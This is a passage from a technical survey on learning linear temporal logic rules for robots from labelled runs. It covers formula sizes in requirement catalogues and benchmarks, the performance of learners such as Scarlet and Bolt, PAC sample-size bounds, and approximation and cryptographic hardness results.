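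The exception is their pattern for mission phases, in which each phase leads to an event and each event starts the next phase. One example goes from launch to burnout, then to the separation phase, then to insertion into a transfer orbit. Each link in such a chain has 15 nodes, and joining these three links takes two ∧ operators, for a total of 47 nodes. A simpler version, which uses G(p → F q) or G(p → X q) for each link, has 17 nodes in total, but it is stricter because it applies at every step of a phase, not only at its start.

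### From one requirement to a whole task

All of these surveys measure requirements one at a time, but a robot has to meet all its requirements at once, and many small requirements can add up to a very large formula. The lift in the earlier example needs the same seven-node rule for every floor, so with ten floors the conjunction has 79 nodes. The 11 Spectra applications that Menghi and colleagues examined had between 1 and 159 requirements each, with a median of 29. If each requirement has five nodes, the conjunction has 173 nodes for the median application and 953 for the largest. These were specifications for robot software, so they probably contain details that nobody would mention when giving a robot an errand.

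For an errand, the simplest case is a list of subgoals in order:

F(x₁ ∧ F(x₂ ∧ … F xᵣ)).

With r subgoals, the formula has r F's, r propositions and r − 1 ∧'s, which makes 3r − 1 nodes. If the order doesn't matter, the formula is F x₁ ∧ F x₂ ∧ … ∧ F xᵣ, which is the same size.

This formula requires less than people often mean by "in order", just as the delivery rule allows a pointless delivery before the pickup. Menghi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office. F(kitchen ∧ F office) has five nodes, but it allows an extra visit to the office first. To forbid that, they add "no office until the kitchen":

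F(kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen).

That doubles the size to ten nodes, but (¬office U kitchen) ∧ F office has the same meaning and only seven. Its first clause already rules out visiting the office before the kitchen, so the second only has to require a visit to the office. In general, adding an ordering clause for each pair of neighbouring subgoals gives 8r − 6 nodes, while the shorter form needs 5r − 3.

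| Subgoals | In order, early visits allowed | Early visits forbidden, as in the example | Early visits forbidden, shorter form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 14 | 34 | 22 |
| 9 | 26 | 66 | 42 |
| 10 | 29 | 74 | 47 |

The size that matters for an exact learner is that of the smallest equivalent formula, so counts from published formulas can overstate the difficulty.

Even so, rules for whole tasks soon become too large to find by plain enumeration. With five letters and the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, there are about 585 billion formulas of size 14 or less, and roughly 10²³ of size 26 or less. If the rule is known to be a chain of nine given subgoals, a learner has only 362,880 orders to try.

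Labelling each requirement separately would also help, because a learner could then look for ten formulas of size five instead of one formula of size 59. But in the passive learning problem, the owner labels whole runs. A negative label means that the robot broke some part of the rule, but the learner isn't told which part, so it has to find a formula for the whole task.

### Instruction datasets

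Some datasets pair English instructions for robots with LTL formulas. Researchers chose most of these formulas, so their sizes may not be typical of the rules people give.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) compares several datasets of sentences paired with formulas. Two older ones, Cleanup World and GLTL, contain 3,371 and 11,109 sentences, but each has only 37 different formulas, over four propositions. A typical command sends the robot to the blue room and then the green room, which can be written as a formula with five nodes. The paper also introduces three datasets, each with more than 5,000 different formulas. All of these formulas come from 43 templates filled in with different actions and objects, so they differ mostly in what the rules are about. The largest formula among the paper's printed examples has nine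 nodes.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) has 1,000 generated robot tasks. Of these, 365 need at most two propositions, 440 need three or four, and 195 need more than four. In one task from the middle group, the robot must pick up a bottle from a certain kitchen and never enter a certain living room. The formula for this task, F(k ∧ p) ∧ G¬r, has eight nodes, about the size of the delivery rule.

Other datasets have larger formulas. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) uses 200 pairs of instructions and formulas to train a language model. The formulas have two to ten temporal operators, with a median of six, while the delivery rule has three. A plain chain of six subgoals also has six temporal operators and a size of 17, so formulas in this set are probably about twice as large as the delivery rule.

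None of this shows what people typically ask for. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) used a program to draw random formulas within a set range of sizes. That is a sensible way to test translation software, but it doesn't measure how large people's rules are.

### Household chores

Household benchmarks are closer to real requests, but most don't use LTL, so the size of their rules has to be worked out from the number of goals. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 long tasks in simulated homes, such as setting up a study with a laptop, a mug of pens, a cup of coffee and a lit lamp. GPT-5 suggested objects and their desired states, and human annotators designed the tasks around them. The tasks average nine goals, and a person typically needs more than 500 steps to finish one. An LTL formula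 for nine goals has 26 nodes, whether the goals form a chain or an unordered list.

However, the benchmark checks only the state of the house at the end, which makes the rule smaller. On a finite trace, FG means "at the last step", so "all nine conditions hold at the end" is FG(x₁ ∧ … ∧ x₉), which has 19 nodes. Such a rule is a checklist whose only temporal part is "at the end".

The same is true of *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a set of 100 chores from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. The chores involve 10.5 objects on average and up to 34, and their goals are logical conditions on the final state. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) crowdsourced definitions of 1,000 activities in a logic designed for laypeople, so it is one of the few collections that don't depend on experts in temporal logic. But the definitions cover only starting and goal conditions, so they can't show how often ordinary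 people care about order or what happens along the way.

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, do include order. In one of their tasks, two toys go into a toy box, and after that two plants go on a shelf, next to each other. Their checking program uses five propositions, p₁ and p₂ for the toys and p₃ to p₅ for the plants, and requires the toys to come first. In LTL this is

¬(p₃ ∨ p₄ ∨ p₅) U (p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ F(p₃ ∧ p₄ ∧ p₅)),

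with 17 nodes. A language model drafted the instructions, and annotators then edited them to balance the types of task. The share of tasks with an order therefore reflects the design of the benchmark more than what people ask for.

Another of their tasks shows how much a formula's size depends on the available propositions. The robot has to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. With propositions such as "two cups are in the kitchen", the rule is a chain of three subgoals with eight nodes. But the robot must use the same two cups throughout, and any two will do. Suppose the house has ten cups and the robot's log records only where each cup is and whether it is full. There are 45 possible pairs, and the chain for each pair has 14 nodes. Joining the 45 chains with ∨ gives a formula of 674 nodes. Shorter versions may exist, but none has close to eight nodes.

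One remedy is a richer language. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) describes household goals in a fragment of LTL with extra symbols for "every object", "some object" and "exactly n objects". Another remedy is to give the learner propositions such as "the same two cups are now full", but then someone has to know in advance that pairs of cups matter. Adding such propositions for everything in the house would create the other difficulty from the hardness proofs, where the rule is small but concerns one of very many things.

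### What people leave unsaid

The counts so far cover only written requirements. A person who asks for coffee also expects the robot not to scald anyone, break the mug or leave the tap running. Ten such prohibitions add 22 nodes to the rule if one G covers them all.

Written requirements are often incomplete, even when experts wrote them for other experts. Etumi and colleagues found that the documents they studied often left out timing, which they mostly had to infer from their understanding of the mission. When they showed their new patterns to five experts on space and other robots, the experts kept raising exceptions. For example, a robot that loses its connection should try to reconnect, but only for a limited time before doing something else. A robot may also be allowed to enter a forbidden zone if it leaves soon. Each exception would make the rule larger, and some need exact time limits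 or probabilities, which standard LTL doesn't have.

It can also be unclear which rule a sentence expresses. Two members of Menghi's team independently chose the patterns they thought expressed each requirement from the programming tools. Of the 370 requirements that the catalogue could express, they marked 102 as ambiguous, chose different patterns for another 156 that neither had found ambiguous, and agreed on 112. Different combinations of patterns sometimes amount to the same rule, so they may have disagreed less than these counts suggest. But as the kitchen and office example shows, a different reading can change both what the robot may do and the size of the formula.

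The way a person labels the runs determines how many of their unstated requirements a learner must recover. If the owner accepts every run in which the parcel arrives and the robot avoids the restricted room, the target rule has nine nodes, even if the owner cares about other things. If the owner also rejects a run because the robot knocked over a vase, the target rule must include the vase, even though the owner didn't mention it when giving the task.

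## How far do existing learners get before they run out of time?

The best current learner for ordinary processors finds a consistent formula within a minute for 92% of the tasks in a benchmark that combines the public ones. It finds short patterns, like those most common in written requirements, in a fraction of a second. Its results on long lists of subgoals are mixed, and it often fails on tasks designed to be hard. It can guarantee that its formula is the smallest only up to about eight nodes, and the delivery rule has nine.

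### Fifteen minutes for three nodes

Neider and Gavran's 2018 program, Flie, is an exact learner. It uses a SAT solver to look for a consistent formula of size one, then size two, and so on. Such learners often scale badly, which Neider and Roy attribute to general-purpose solvers lacking search techniques designed for temporal formulas.

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) introduced a heuristic learner called Scarlet. It searches for formulas that describe events in a fixed order, such as F(a ∧ F b), and joins them with ∧ and ∨. It never uses the until operator. It outputs the first consistent formula it finds and keeps looking for smaller ones.

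A test from a few years ago compared three learners, Flie, SySLite and Scarlet, on 256 samples generated from eight formulas for common patterns in Dwyer and colleagues' survey of requirements. Each sample had 50 to 2,000 traces of 8 to 15 steps, and each program had 15 minutes per sample. Flie, an exact learner, ran out of time on 85 samples, about a third of the total. SySLite, which enumerates formulas, ran out of time on 36, and Scarlet on 13. Where all three finished, the formulas had about three nodes on average.

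### Bolt and its benchmark

*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster learner called Bolt. It builds every formula up to size eight and returns the first consistent one. If none is consistent, it combines them using only ∧ and ∨, and keeps the 100 most accurate combinations of each size.

The benchmark has 15,595 tasks in ten families. The traces have 16, 32 or 64 steps, and a sample usually has 5, 20 or 100 traces with each label. Each learner had 60 seconds per task.

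| Family | What the tasks are about | Tasks | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | common short patterns | 81 | 74 | 81 |
| Random conjuncts | several formulas joined with ∧ | 8,172 | 7,549 | 8,074 |
| Random Boolean combinations | patterns combined at random | 1,499 | 771 | 1,440 |
| Ordered sequence | stages in a fixed order | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Subword | subgoals in a fixed order | 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 |
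| Subset | subgoals in any order | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| Single counter, double counter, Nim | counters and a game | 127 | 47 | 51 |
| Hamming | near-copies of one trace | 500 | 3 | 304 |
| All | | 15,595 | 11,468 (74%) | 14,374 (92%) |

Bolt's average time on the 81 common patterns rounds to 0.00 seconds. These tasks are the closest to the single requirements in Dwyer's survey, so running time is no longer a concern for rules like "never enter the restricted room".

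The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of tasks, because random conjuncts make up more than half of the benchmark. Without them, Bolt solves 85% and Scarlet 53%. Bolt solves 99% of the random conjuncts, which are still relevant to robots because a long task often consists of several small requirements that must all hold.

Bolt took an average of 2.05 seconds on the tasks it solved, compared with 4.21 seconds for Scarlet on the tasks Scarlet solved. These averages understate Bolt's lead, because Bolt's includes many tasks that Scarlet couldn't solve. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the benchmark.

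Bolt's formulas are also small. Bathie and colleagues compared each returned formula with the smallest one that any of their runs had found for the same task. On average, Bolt's formulas were 1.01 times that size and Scarlet's were 1.15 times that size. For large formulas, though, the smallest one found may not be the smallest that exists.

### Why exhaustive search stops near size eight

According to Bathie and colleagues, full enumeration can't go much beyond size eight. One reason is memory. Bolt records where each formula is true, at every step of every trace, which lets it discard formulas that behave identically on the sample. With 200 traces of 64 steps, that is 12,800 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes, per formula. If it kept every formula over the delivery rule's four letters, with ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨ and U allowed, it would need this much storage:

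| Largest size | Number of formulas | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 million | 8 GB |
| 9 | 48 million | 77 GB |
| 10 | 454 million | 726 GB |

The machines in the experiments had 384 GB. Discarding duplicates reduces these figures a lot, but every additional proposition increases them. Size nine was easy for the four labelled delivery runs because they have only ten steps in total.

Bolt is an exact learner up to size eight and a heuristic one above that. The rule against a second pickup before a delivery, G(a → X(¬a U b)), has eight nodes, so it is just within the exact range. The delivery rule, G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b), has nine, but its two parts have three and five, so Bolt would have both in memory and would only need to join them. A large rule made of small independent requirements is therefore much easier for Bolt than an equally large rule with nested operators.

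Scarlet can learn larger formulas because it doesn't enumerate every formula, but Bathie and colleagues report that it isn't reliable above 15 nodes. A chain of five subgoals has 14 nodes and a chain of six has 17. The household chores in the previous section averaged nine goals, or 26 nodes.

### Long lists of subgoals

Three of the families resemble lists of things to do. The ordered sequence family has rules of the form x₁ U (x₂ U (x₃ …)), where U means "until". Despite the name, a robot may skip every stage except the last, since x₁ U (x₂ U x₃) is true on a run that starts with x₃. These rules therefore describe phases more than tasks to complete. Bolt solved all 2,160 of these tasks, in 0.28 seconds on average. Scarlet solved 55%, and its formulas were about 70% larger than the shortest known ones, presumably because it has to express the rule without the until operator.

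The rules in the subword family are more like an errand. They have the form F(x₁ ∧ X F(x₂ ∧ …)). This is the chain of subgoals from the previous section, with an X added so that each subgoal comes at a later step than the one before. Bolt solved 94% of these tasks and Scarlet solved 42%. Bolt took 8.56 seconds on average, longer than for any other family.

The subset family drops the order, so the rule is a checklist, F x₁ ∧ F x₂ ∧ F x₃ and so on. Bolt solved only 60% of these tasks, while Scarlet solved 72%. These tasks account for 718 of Bolt's 1,221 failures.

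This is odd, because a checklist is a string of two-node formulas joined with ∧, which should suit Bolt's method. The number of propositions is a more likely cause than trace length. A longer checklist has more propositions, and Bolt has to enumerate all formulas up to size eight over all of them before it starts combining any formulas. Trace length doesn't explain the result, since Bolt solved 59% of the checklist tasks with traces of 16 or 32 steps and 62% of those with 64.

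Bathie and colleagues also ran a 2024 learner on the same tasks. It enumerates formulas on a graphics processor (GPU), testing many in parallel. It can't handle traces of 64 steps or more, which left 11,038 tasks with shorter traces. It solved 99% of these, and Bolt solved 93%. Both took about 2.5 seconds on average.

| Family | GPU learner, 16 or 32 steps | Bolt, 16 or 32 steps | Bolt, 64 steps |
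|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered sequence | 1,440 of 1,440 | 1,440 of 1,440 | 720 of 720 |
| Subword | 1,242 of 1,256 | 1,182 of 1,256 | no tasks |
| Subset | 1,174 of 1,200 | 710 of 1,200 | 372 of 600 |
| Hamming | 308 of 320 | 284 of 320 | 20 of 180 |
| All | 10,948 of 11,038 | 10,259 of 11,038 | 4,115 of 4,557 |

The GPU learner solved 98% of the checklists, so Bolt's failures there reflect how Bolt searches more than any difficulty in checklists themselves.

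Raha and colleagues varied the number of subgoals from two to five, with 200 traces of ten steps in each sample. Scarlet's running time grew almost exponentially with the size of the rule. In a separate test with three subgoals, it grew only about linearly with the number of traces. Scarlet could handle up to 50,000 traces when the order of the subgoals didn't matter, but began to fail at 6,000 when it did. Nobody will label that many runs by hand, so the size of the rule is the main limit.

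On checklists of five items, Scarlet found the original rule in 0.7 seconds on average. It then searched for a smaller formula until the 15-minute limit. The slow part was ruling out all the smaller formulas, which is necessary only if the learner must guarantee a minimal one.

All of these tests use shorter traces than an afternoon of chores would produce. The longest traces in Bolt's benchmark have 64 steps, while a person typically needs more than 500 to finish one of the household tasks. A log that records only changes would be shorter, but someone has to decide which changes to record.

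### Tasks built to be hard

Each Hamming task has one positive trace and many negative ones, made by changing a few bits of the positive trace. It is as if the robot's owner accepted one run and rejected a hundred copies of it, each altered at one or two arbitrary moments. Any formula consistent with the labels must depend on all the altered moments, and it tends to be large because no short rule produced the labels. Scarlet solved three of the 500 tasks.

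Bolt solved 89% of the Hamming tasks whose traces had 16 or 32 steps, but only 11% of those with 64. Longer traces made no such difference on the other families in the table above. A formula that has to single out particular moments grows with the number of those moments, whereas "pick up, then deliver" stays the same size however long the trace is.

The hardness proof with the robot's full tour of the shelves has a similar form, with one good run and many slightly different bad ones. But near-misses alone don't make learning hard. Suppose the owner has a short rule and applies it correctly to a hundred near-copies of a good run. That rule is consistent with the sample, so the smallest consistent formula can't be larger. A learner that tries formulas in order of size will stop at the owner's rule or earlier.

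Rules can also be large without being arbitrary. The counter and Nim families come from a competition for programs that build systems from LTL specifications, and Bolt solved only 51 of their 127 tasks. Their rules describe how a counter changes at each step or how to play a game, which is closer to engineering than to giving someone an errand.

### Learners from 2026

No learner from 2026 appears to have beaten Bolt on this benchmark. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) still names Scarlet and Bolt as the tools for finite traces. Its own learner handles a different class of formulas, which separate what a system must do from what it may assume about its environment. Law, Fionda and colleagues propose a new approach to learning LTLf formulas, but they also describe the combinatorial search as a significant challenge. Learners that can make queries need time limits too. Roy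 and Huang stop a run of their SAT-based learner after 200,000 solver calls or ten minutes.

*On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) provides an outside test of Bolt. It uses Bolt to learn rules with time limits, such as "q follows p within two seconds", which LTL can't express. A program first turns timing differences between the traces into extra propositions, then passes the sample to Bolt. On traces from a model of a railway crossing, Bolt took 33 seconds with 100 traces of each label and failed with 300. When the program first removed redundant propositions, Bolt could handle 600 of each but not 750. This is consistent with the theory, in which fewer propositions make the search much easier.

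### "Solved" means that the formula fits

Bathie and colleagues generated most of the samples by translating a known formula into an automaton and drawing random accepted and rejected runs from it. The labels are therefore always correct, and the learner already has the propositions it needs. People make mistakes and choose examples for their own reasons, so a benchmark like this measures how fast a search is but doesn't measure how well it would work on a person's examples.

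Nor does a solved task mean that the learner recovered the original formula. It means only that the returned formula is consistent with the sample. Consider the chain a, b, c, d, which as F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F(c ∧ F d))) has 11 nodes, too many for Bolt's full enumeration. Bolt could instead join two chains of eight nodes each:

F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) ∧ F(b ∧ F(c ∧ F d)).

This formula is true whenever the robot does all four jobs in order, so it fits every positive trace. But it is also true on b·c·d·a·b·c, where the robot never does all four in order. Unless the sample contains a negative trace like this one, the benchmark would count the formula as a solution.

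With 100 training traces of each label and no propositions removed, Ho and colleagues' formulas correctly classified between 81% and 94% of 10,000 unseen traces, depending on the length of the training traces. A program may quickly find a formula that is consistent with the training traces but isn't the one the person intended.

### An earlier case: learning automata

Finding the smallest finite automaton consistent with a set of examples is also NP-hard, as Gold proved in 1978, but people still learn automata in practice, usually by state merging. The program starts with a large tree-shaped automaton that reproduces the examples, then merges pairs of states as long as the result still fits them. This doesn't guarantee the smallest automaton. Ho and colleagues describe state merging as the dominant way to learn timed automata from a fixed set of traces.

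In 1992 Kevin Lang reported experiments showing that state merging could approximately learn automata from sparse examples, provided that both the automaton and the examples were random. The Abbadingo One contest in 1997 also used random automata, and to solve a problem an entry had to classify at least 99% of unseen strings correctly. Rodney Price, one of the winners, had his program make the best-supported merges first. These results are stronger than "solved" in Bolt's benchmark because they measure accuracy on new strings.

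These results support the view that NP-hardness need not prevent learning in typical cases, but whether a case is typical depends on the examples as well as the rule. The delivery rule needs an automaton with only four states, yet random examples would teach a learner little about it. If each step of a 50-step run is a pickup, a delivery, a visit to the restricted room or a pause with equal probability, fewer than one run in a million avoids the restricted room. Nearly every example would be negative because it enters that room, so the learner would have almost no evidence about pickups and deliveries.

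## Does accepting a larger formula avoid the hardness?

Accepting a larger formula sometimes avoids the hardness. A formula doesn't have to be the smallest to predict well, and when a rule is a list of simple requirements, a program can quickly find a formula that is somewhat larger than necessary but good enough. If some common cryptographic assumptions are right, no efficient method can always do this for LTL as a whole. But that result concerns formulas that grow with the number of propositions, so it doesn't apply to rules of a fixed small size.

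### How many examples are enough?

Suppose a source produces runs independently at random, and the owner labels every one correctly. The error of a formula is the probability that it misclassifies the next run from that source. The learner chooses from a finite class H of formulas, such as all those of size 15 or less, and the owner's rule is in H. This is a case of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

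The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* proves in a few steps that enough examples make every consistent formula in H accurate:

1. Take a formula whose error is greater than ε. It fits one random run with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent runs with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| formulas like this. The probability that at least one of them fits all m runs is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm).
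3. That probability is at most δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many runs, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every consistent formula in H has error at most ε. The guarantee is the same for the smallest and largest consistent formulas in H.

For five letters and the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, there are at most 40ᵏ formulas of size k or less. With ε = δ = 0.05, the learner needs this many labelled runs:

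| Largest size k | Runs needed, using the bound 40ᵏ | Runs needed, using the actual number of formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 430 | about 230 |
| 9 | about 720 | about 390 |
| 15 | about 1,170 | about 640 |

Tripling the allowed number of nodes requires less than three times as many runs, because the number of runs needed depends on the logarithm of the number of formulas. Each extra node adds about 74 runs in the middle column.

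Adding propositions increases the number of runs needed even less. With 1,000 propositions instead of five, learning a formula of size ten takes about 1,720 runs instead of 800, although the search becomes far harder.

These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, and a learner can succeed by luck with far fewer. They are still large for someone who has to label the runs by hand. The delivery rule is one of about 48 million formulas of size nine or less over its four letters, so about 414 runs would be enough. With the owner's four labelled runs, the argument guarantees only that the error is at most 99.4%.

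### How much larger than the smallest?

The argument so far fixes the largest size in advance. A learner that can't find the smallest formula may return larger ones as the sample grows, and then H grows too. Blumer and colleagues (1987), in a paper also called *Occam's razor*, showed that this is fine as long as the formula stays appreciably shorter than the data. In the textbook version of their theorem, the output may be as long as

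(n · s)^α · m^β,

where n is the length of an example, s is the size of the target rule, m is the number of examples, and α and β are constants with β below 1. A learner that always keeps within such a limit is an Occam algorithm. If it also runs in polynomial time, it learns efficiently in Valiant's sense.

The power β matters a great deal in practice. For a target rule of nine nodes over five letters, with the bound 40ᵏ and the same ε and δ, the requirements are:

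| Size of the learner's formula | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| smallest possible | about 720 |
| up to 3 times the smallest | about 2,050 |
| up to 1 + ln m times the smallest | about 6,560 |
| up to √m times the smallest | about 441,000 |
| one node for every run | no number is enough |

A formula several times too large is therefore acceptable, and a logarithmic factor is tolerable. A factor of √m is acceptable in theory, but it would require people to label 441,000 runs, which is impractical.

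The easy construction, which lists differences between the examples, fails this test. With 100 positive and 100 negative runs of 50 steps each, its formula can have 519,999 nodes, although the sample contains only 10,000 letters. Writing out each positive run in full takes only 148 nodes per run, but that formula also grows in proportion to the number of positive runs. It accepts only runs that begin with one of the positive examples, so it rejects nearly every new run, including good ones. The textbook chapter makes the same point about a learner that stores its sample in a table and so would not be expected to predict anything.

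Such a list can fit any labels, even ones the owner chose by flipping a coin, so its fit is no evidence that the learner has found a pattern. Short formulas can't fit every labeling because there are too few of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to label 1,000 runs, but at most about 10²⁴ formulas of size 15 or less over five letters, so it is extremely unlikely that any of them would fit labels chosen by coin flip.

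Efficient learning also implies compression under certain conditions. Board and Pitt showed that an efficient learner can then be turned into an Occam algorithm, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) extends their result to the more common versions of the PAC model.

### What efficient algorithms can guarantee

Mascle and colleagues give a factor-3 approximation algorithm for formulas that use only X and ∧. It returns a consistent formula at most three times the size of the smallest one, or reports that none exists. Formulas of this kind can specify only which letters appear at certain steps, such as "a pickup at step 2 and a delivery at step 3".

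The algorithm first finds the steps at which all positive runs agree. It then repeatedly picks the step that rules out the most remaining negative runs. For example, suppose the only positive run is e·a·b and there are six negative runs:

| Negative run | Steps at which it differs from e·a·b |
|---|---|
| e·r·b | 2 |
| r·r·b | 1, 2 |
| a·r·b | 1, 2 |
| r·a·r | 1, 3 |
| b·a·r | 1, 3 |
| e·a·r | 3 |

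Step 1 rules out four negative runs, while steps 2 and 3 rule out three each, so the algorithm picks step 1. It then has to add both steps 2 and 3 to rule out the remaining negative runs, and returns e ∧ X(a ∧ X b), which has seven nodes. The smallest formula is X(a ∧ X b), with five. The extra condition e makes the larger formula stricter, so it rejects a·a·b, which the smallest one accepts.

The algorithm's result is always less than three times the size of the smallest possible formula. A formula whose last condition is at step L needs at least L nodes, since reaching that step and stating the condition takes L − 1 X's and a letter. Even if the algorithm adds a condition at every step up to L, its formula has 3L − 2 nodes. The algorithm tries every possible last step, including the one in the smallest possible formula, and keeps the smallest result.

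*The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* claimed that, for formulas built from X and ∧, no efficient algorithm could guarantee a result less than log n times the size of the smallest formula, where n is the number of negative runs. Mascle and colleagues corrected this claim because the proof showed only that minimising the number of conditions is hard, and a formula's size also includes its X operators.

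What they report for the NP-hard fragments is:

| Operators | Guarantee of the best known efficient algorithm | Barrier if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| X and ∧ | less than 3 times the smallest | some constant factor above 1 |
| X and ∨ | twice the number of letters, plus 1 | some constant factor above 1 |
| F and ∧, with a growing set of letters | none | (1 − c) ln n, for every constant c > 0 |
| Other NP-hard fragments | none | finding the smallest is NP-hard |

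The limit on approximating formulas with F and ∧ comes from the robot's tour of the shelves, where a good approximation of the smallest formula would give a good approximation of the smallest hitting set. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest hitting set within a factor of (1 − c) ln n unless P = NP. The 2021 paper describes an algorithm with factor n for this fragment, but the longer version omits it.

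A barrier of ln n does little to limit prediction. It is about 4.6 for 100 negative runs and 6.9 for 1,000, and the table of sample sizes shows that a learner can tolerate a factor of that size. The larger problem is that no guarantee is known for richer sets of operators. Most rules for robots need both F and G, often with negation, and nobody has shown that an efficient algorithm can always find a formula within even a large factor of the smallest such formula.

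### Rules that are lists of requirements

If a long task is a list of small requirements and the learner knows what kinds to expect, the learner can use the textbook chapter's method for finding a few relevant conditions among many.

Suppose there are 100 propositions, and every requirement has one of four forms: "p at some point", "never p", "p and later q", or "q follows every p". That makes 20,000 possible requirements. The learner first deletes every requirement that some acceptable run violates. All of the owner's requirements survive this step. The learner then repeatedly picks the surviving requirement that rules out the largest number of the remaining unacceptable runs.

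If the owner's rule has five requirements, every unacceptable run violates at least one of them. At least one of the five therefore rules out a fifth or more of the remaining runs, so each pick leaves at most four fifths of them. Starting with 1,000 unacceptable runs, none are left after 31 picks. The learner considers at most 20,000 requirements for each pick, whereas there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose five of them.

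The formula may have up to 31 requirements when five would do, and a longer formula needs a larger sample. By the same counting argument as before, the learner needs about 8,300 runs in the worst case to reach an error of 5%, compared with about 1,050 for a learner that always finds a list of five. The textbook chapter also describes a version that stops when only a few negative examples remain. It returns a shorter rule but accepts some mistakes on the sample.

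Accepting a larger formula avoids the hardness here, because the NP-hard step is finding the fewest requirements, which is a hitting set problem. The delivery rule, G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b), has the right form because it is a conjunction of two requirements. The method's guarantee doesn't cover a rule with a part that isn't on the list, such as the until in G(a → X(¬a U b)).

### The barrier is much higher for automata

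*The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) proves a far stronger result about finite automata. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent automaton with fewer than optᵏ states for any constant k, where opt is the smallest possible number. If the smallest consistent automaton has 100 states, for instance, a bound of opt³ would allow a million, and no such algorithm can guarantee even that bound in general. The result holds even for a two-letter alphabet, and even if the algorithm may return a regular expression, a regular grammar or a nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several paths at once.

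Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, extended the hardness result to approximation factors of n^(1−c) for every constant c > 0, where n is the sample size. A tree-shaped automaton that stores the sample has about n states, so in the worst case an efficient algorithm can't be guaranteed to do much better than memorising the sample.

Pitt and Warmuth's hardness result doesn't cover LTL formulas. It doesn't automatically extend to them, because a formula can be much shorter than the automaton for the same rule.

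Nor does their theorem show that automata are impossible to learn. As Pitt and Warmuth point out, finding a small consistent automaton is enough for learning but may not be necessary. The learner could return something else that predicts equally well, and for some rules this makes all the difference. Suppose the robot may stop if it is at the dock and unloaded, or at the gate and charged:

(d ∧ u) ∨ (g ∧ c).

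Finding a rule of this form, with two groups of conditions joined by "or", is NP-hard in general. But the same rule can be written as

(d ∨ g) ∧ (d ∨ c) ∧ (u ∨ g) ∧ (u ∨ c).

A learner allowed to use the second form can start with every "or" of at most two conditions and delete those that are false in at least one acceptable example. With 20 propositions, there are only 800 to check. The second form allows many more rules, though, so the learner needs more examples. The sample-size bound gives about 11,150 examples, compared with 940 for the first form.

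### When no output format helps

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) showed that changing the format of the learner's answer does not make Boolean formulas easy to learn in general. The proof reduces code-breaking to learning these formulas.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make her own labelled examples by picking a number x, encrypting it, and labelling the encrypted version with the last bit of x. A formula with the private key built into it can compute this bit, so there is a reasonably short rule to learn. A learner that could predict the bit for new encrypted messages would break the encryption, whether it produced a formula, an automaton or a neural network.

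In RSA, the public key consists of a number e and a number N, the product of two secret primes. The encrypted version of x is r = xᵉ mod N, and the owner decrypts it by raising r to a secret power d, modulo N. Kearns and Valiant include r, r², r⁴, r⁸ and so on, modulo N, in each example. An eavesdropper can compute these powers herself, so they reveal nothing new, but the decrypting formula now only has to multiply the right ones together, which keeps its length polynomial. The learner doesn't have to be very accurate, because earlier work had shown that guessing the last bit of x slightly better than chance is enough to recover all of x.

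An efficient learner for Boolean formulas of polynomial size would solve three problems:

- inverting RSA encryption without the private key,
- factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4,
- recognising quadratic residues, which means telling whether a number is a square modulo N without knowing N's factors.

If even one of these is hard, there is no such learner. When Kearns and Valiant wrote, decades of work had produced no efficient algorithm for any of the three. The assumption that at least one is hard is stronger than P ≠ NP, because P could differ from NP even if all three were easy. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov reached the same conclusion under the same assumptions for learners that can also ask for the labels of examples they make up.

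Combined with the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, this also limits how much an efficient algorithm can compress the sample. Suppose opt is the length of the shortest consistent formula and |S| is the length of the sample. Then for any α and any β below 1, no efficient algorithm can always find a consistent rule of length at most opt^α · |S|^β, even if the rule can be in any format that a computer can evaluate quickly. So accepting a much larger formula doesn't avoid the hardness in the worst case.

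LTL inherits this hardness because it contains Boolean logic. On a one-step trace, F φ and G φ are equivalent to φ, the formula φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ, and X φ is false. An efficient learner for LTL formulas of polynomial size could therefore learn Boolean formulas from one-step traces.

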